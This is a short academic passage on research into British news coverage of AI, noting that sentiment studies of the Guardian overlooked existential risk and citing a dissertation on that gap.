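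In Nguyen and Hekman's analysis, the Guardian's average tone over eleven years was close to neutral. This reveals little about how it handled Bostrom's ideas in 2014, both because the period is so long and because the four risks the software looked for were biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and false information. None of these covers a machine that wipes out humanity while making paperclips. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation on British news coverage, found that other researchers had also studied how the media portrayed AI in general but neglected the existential risks.
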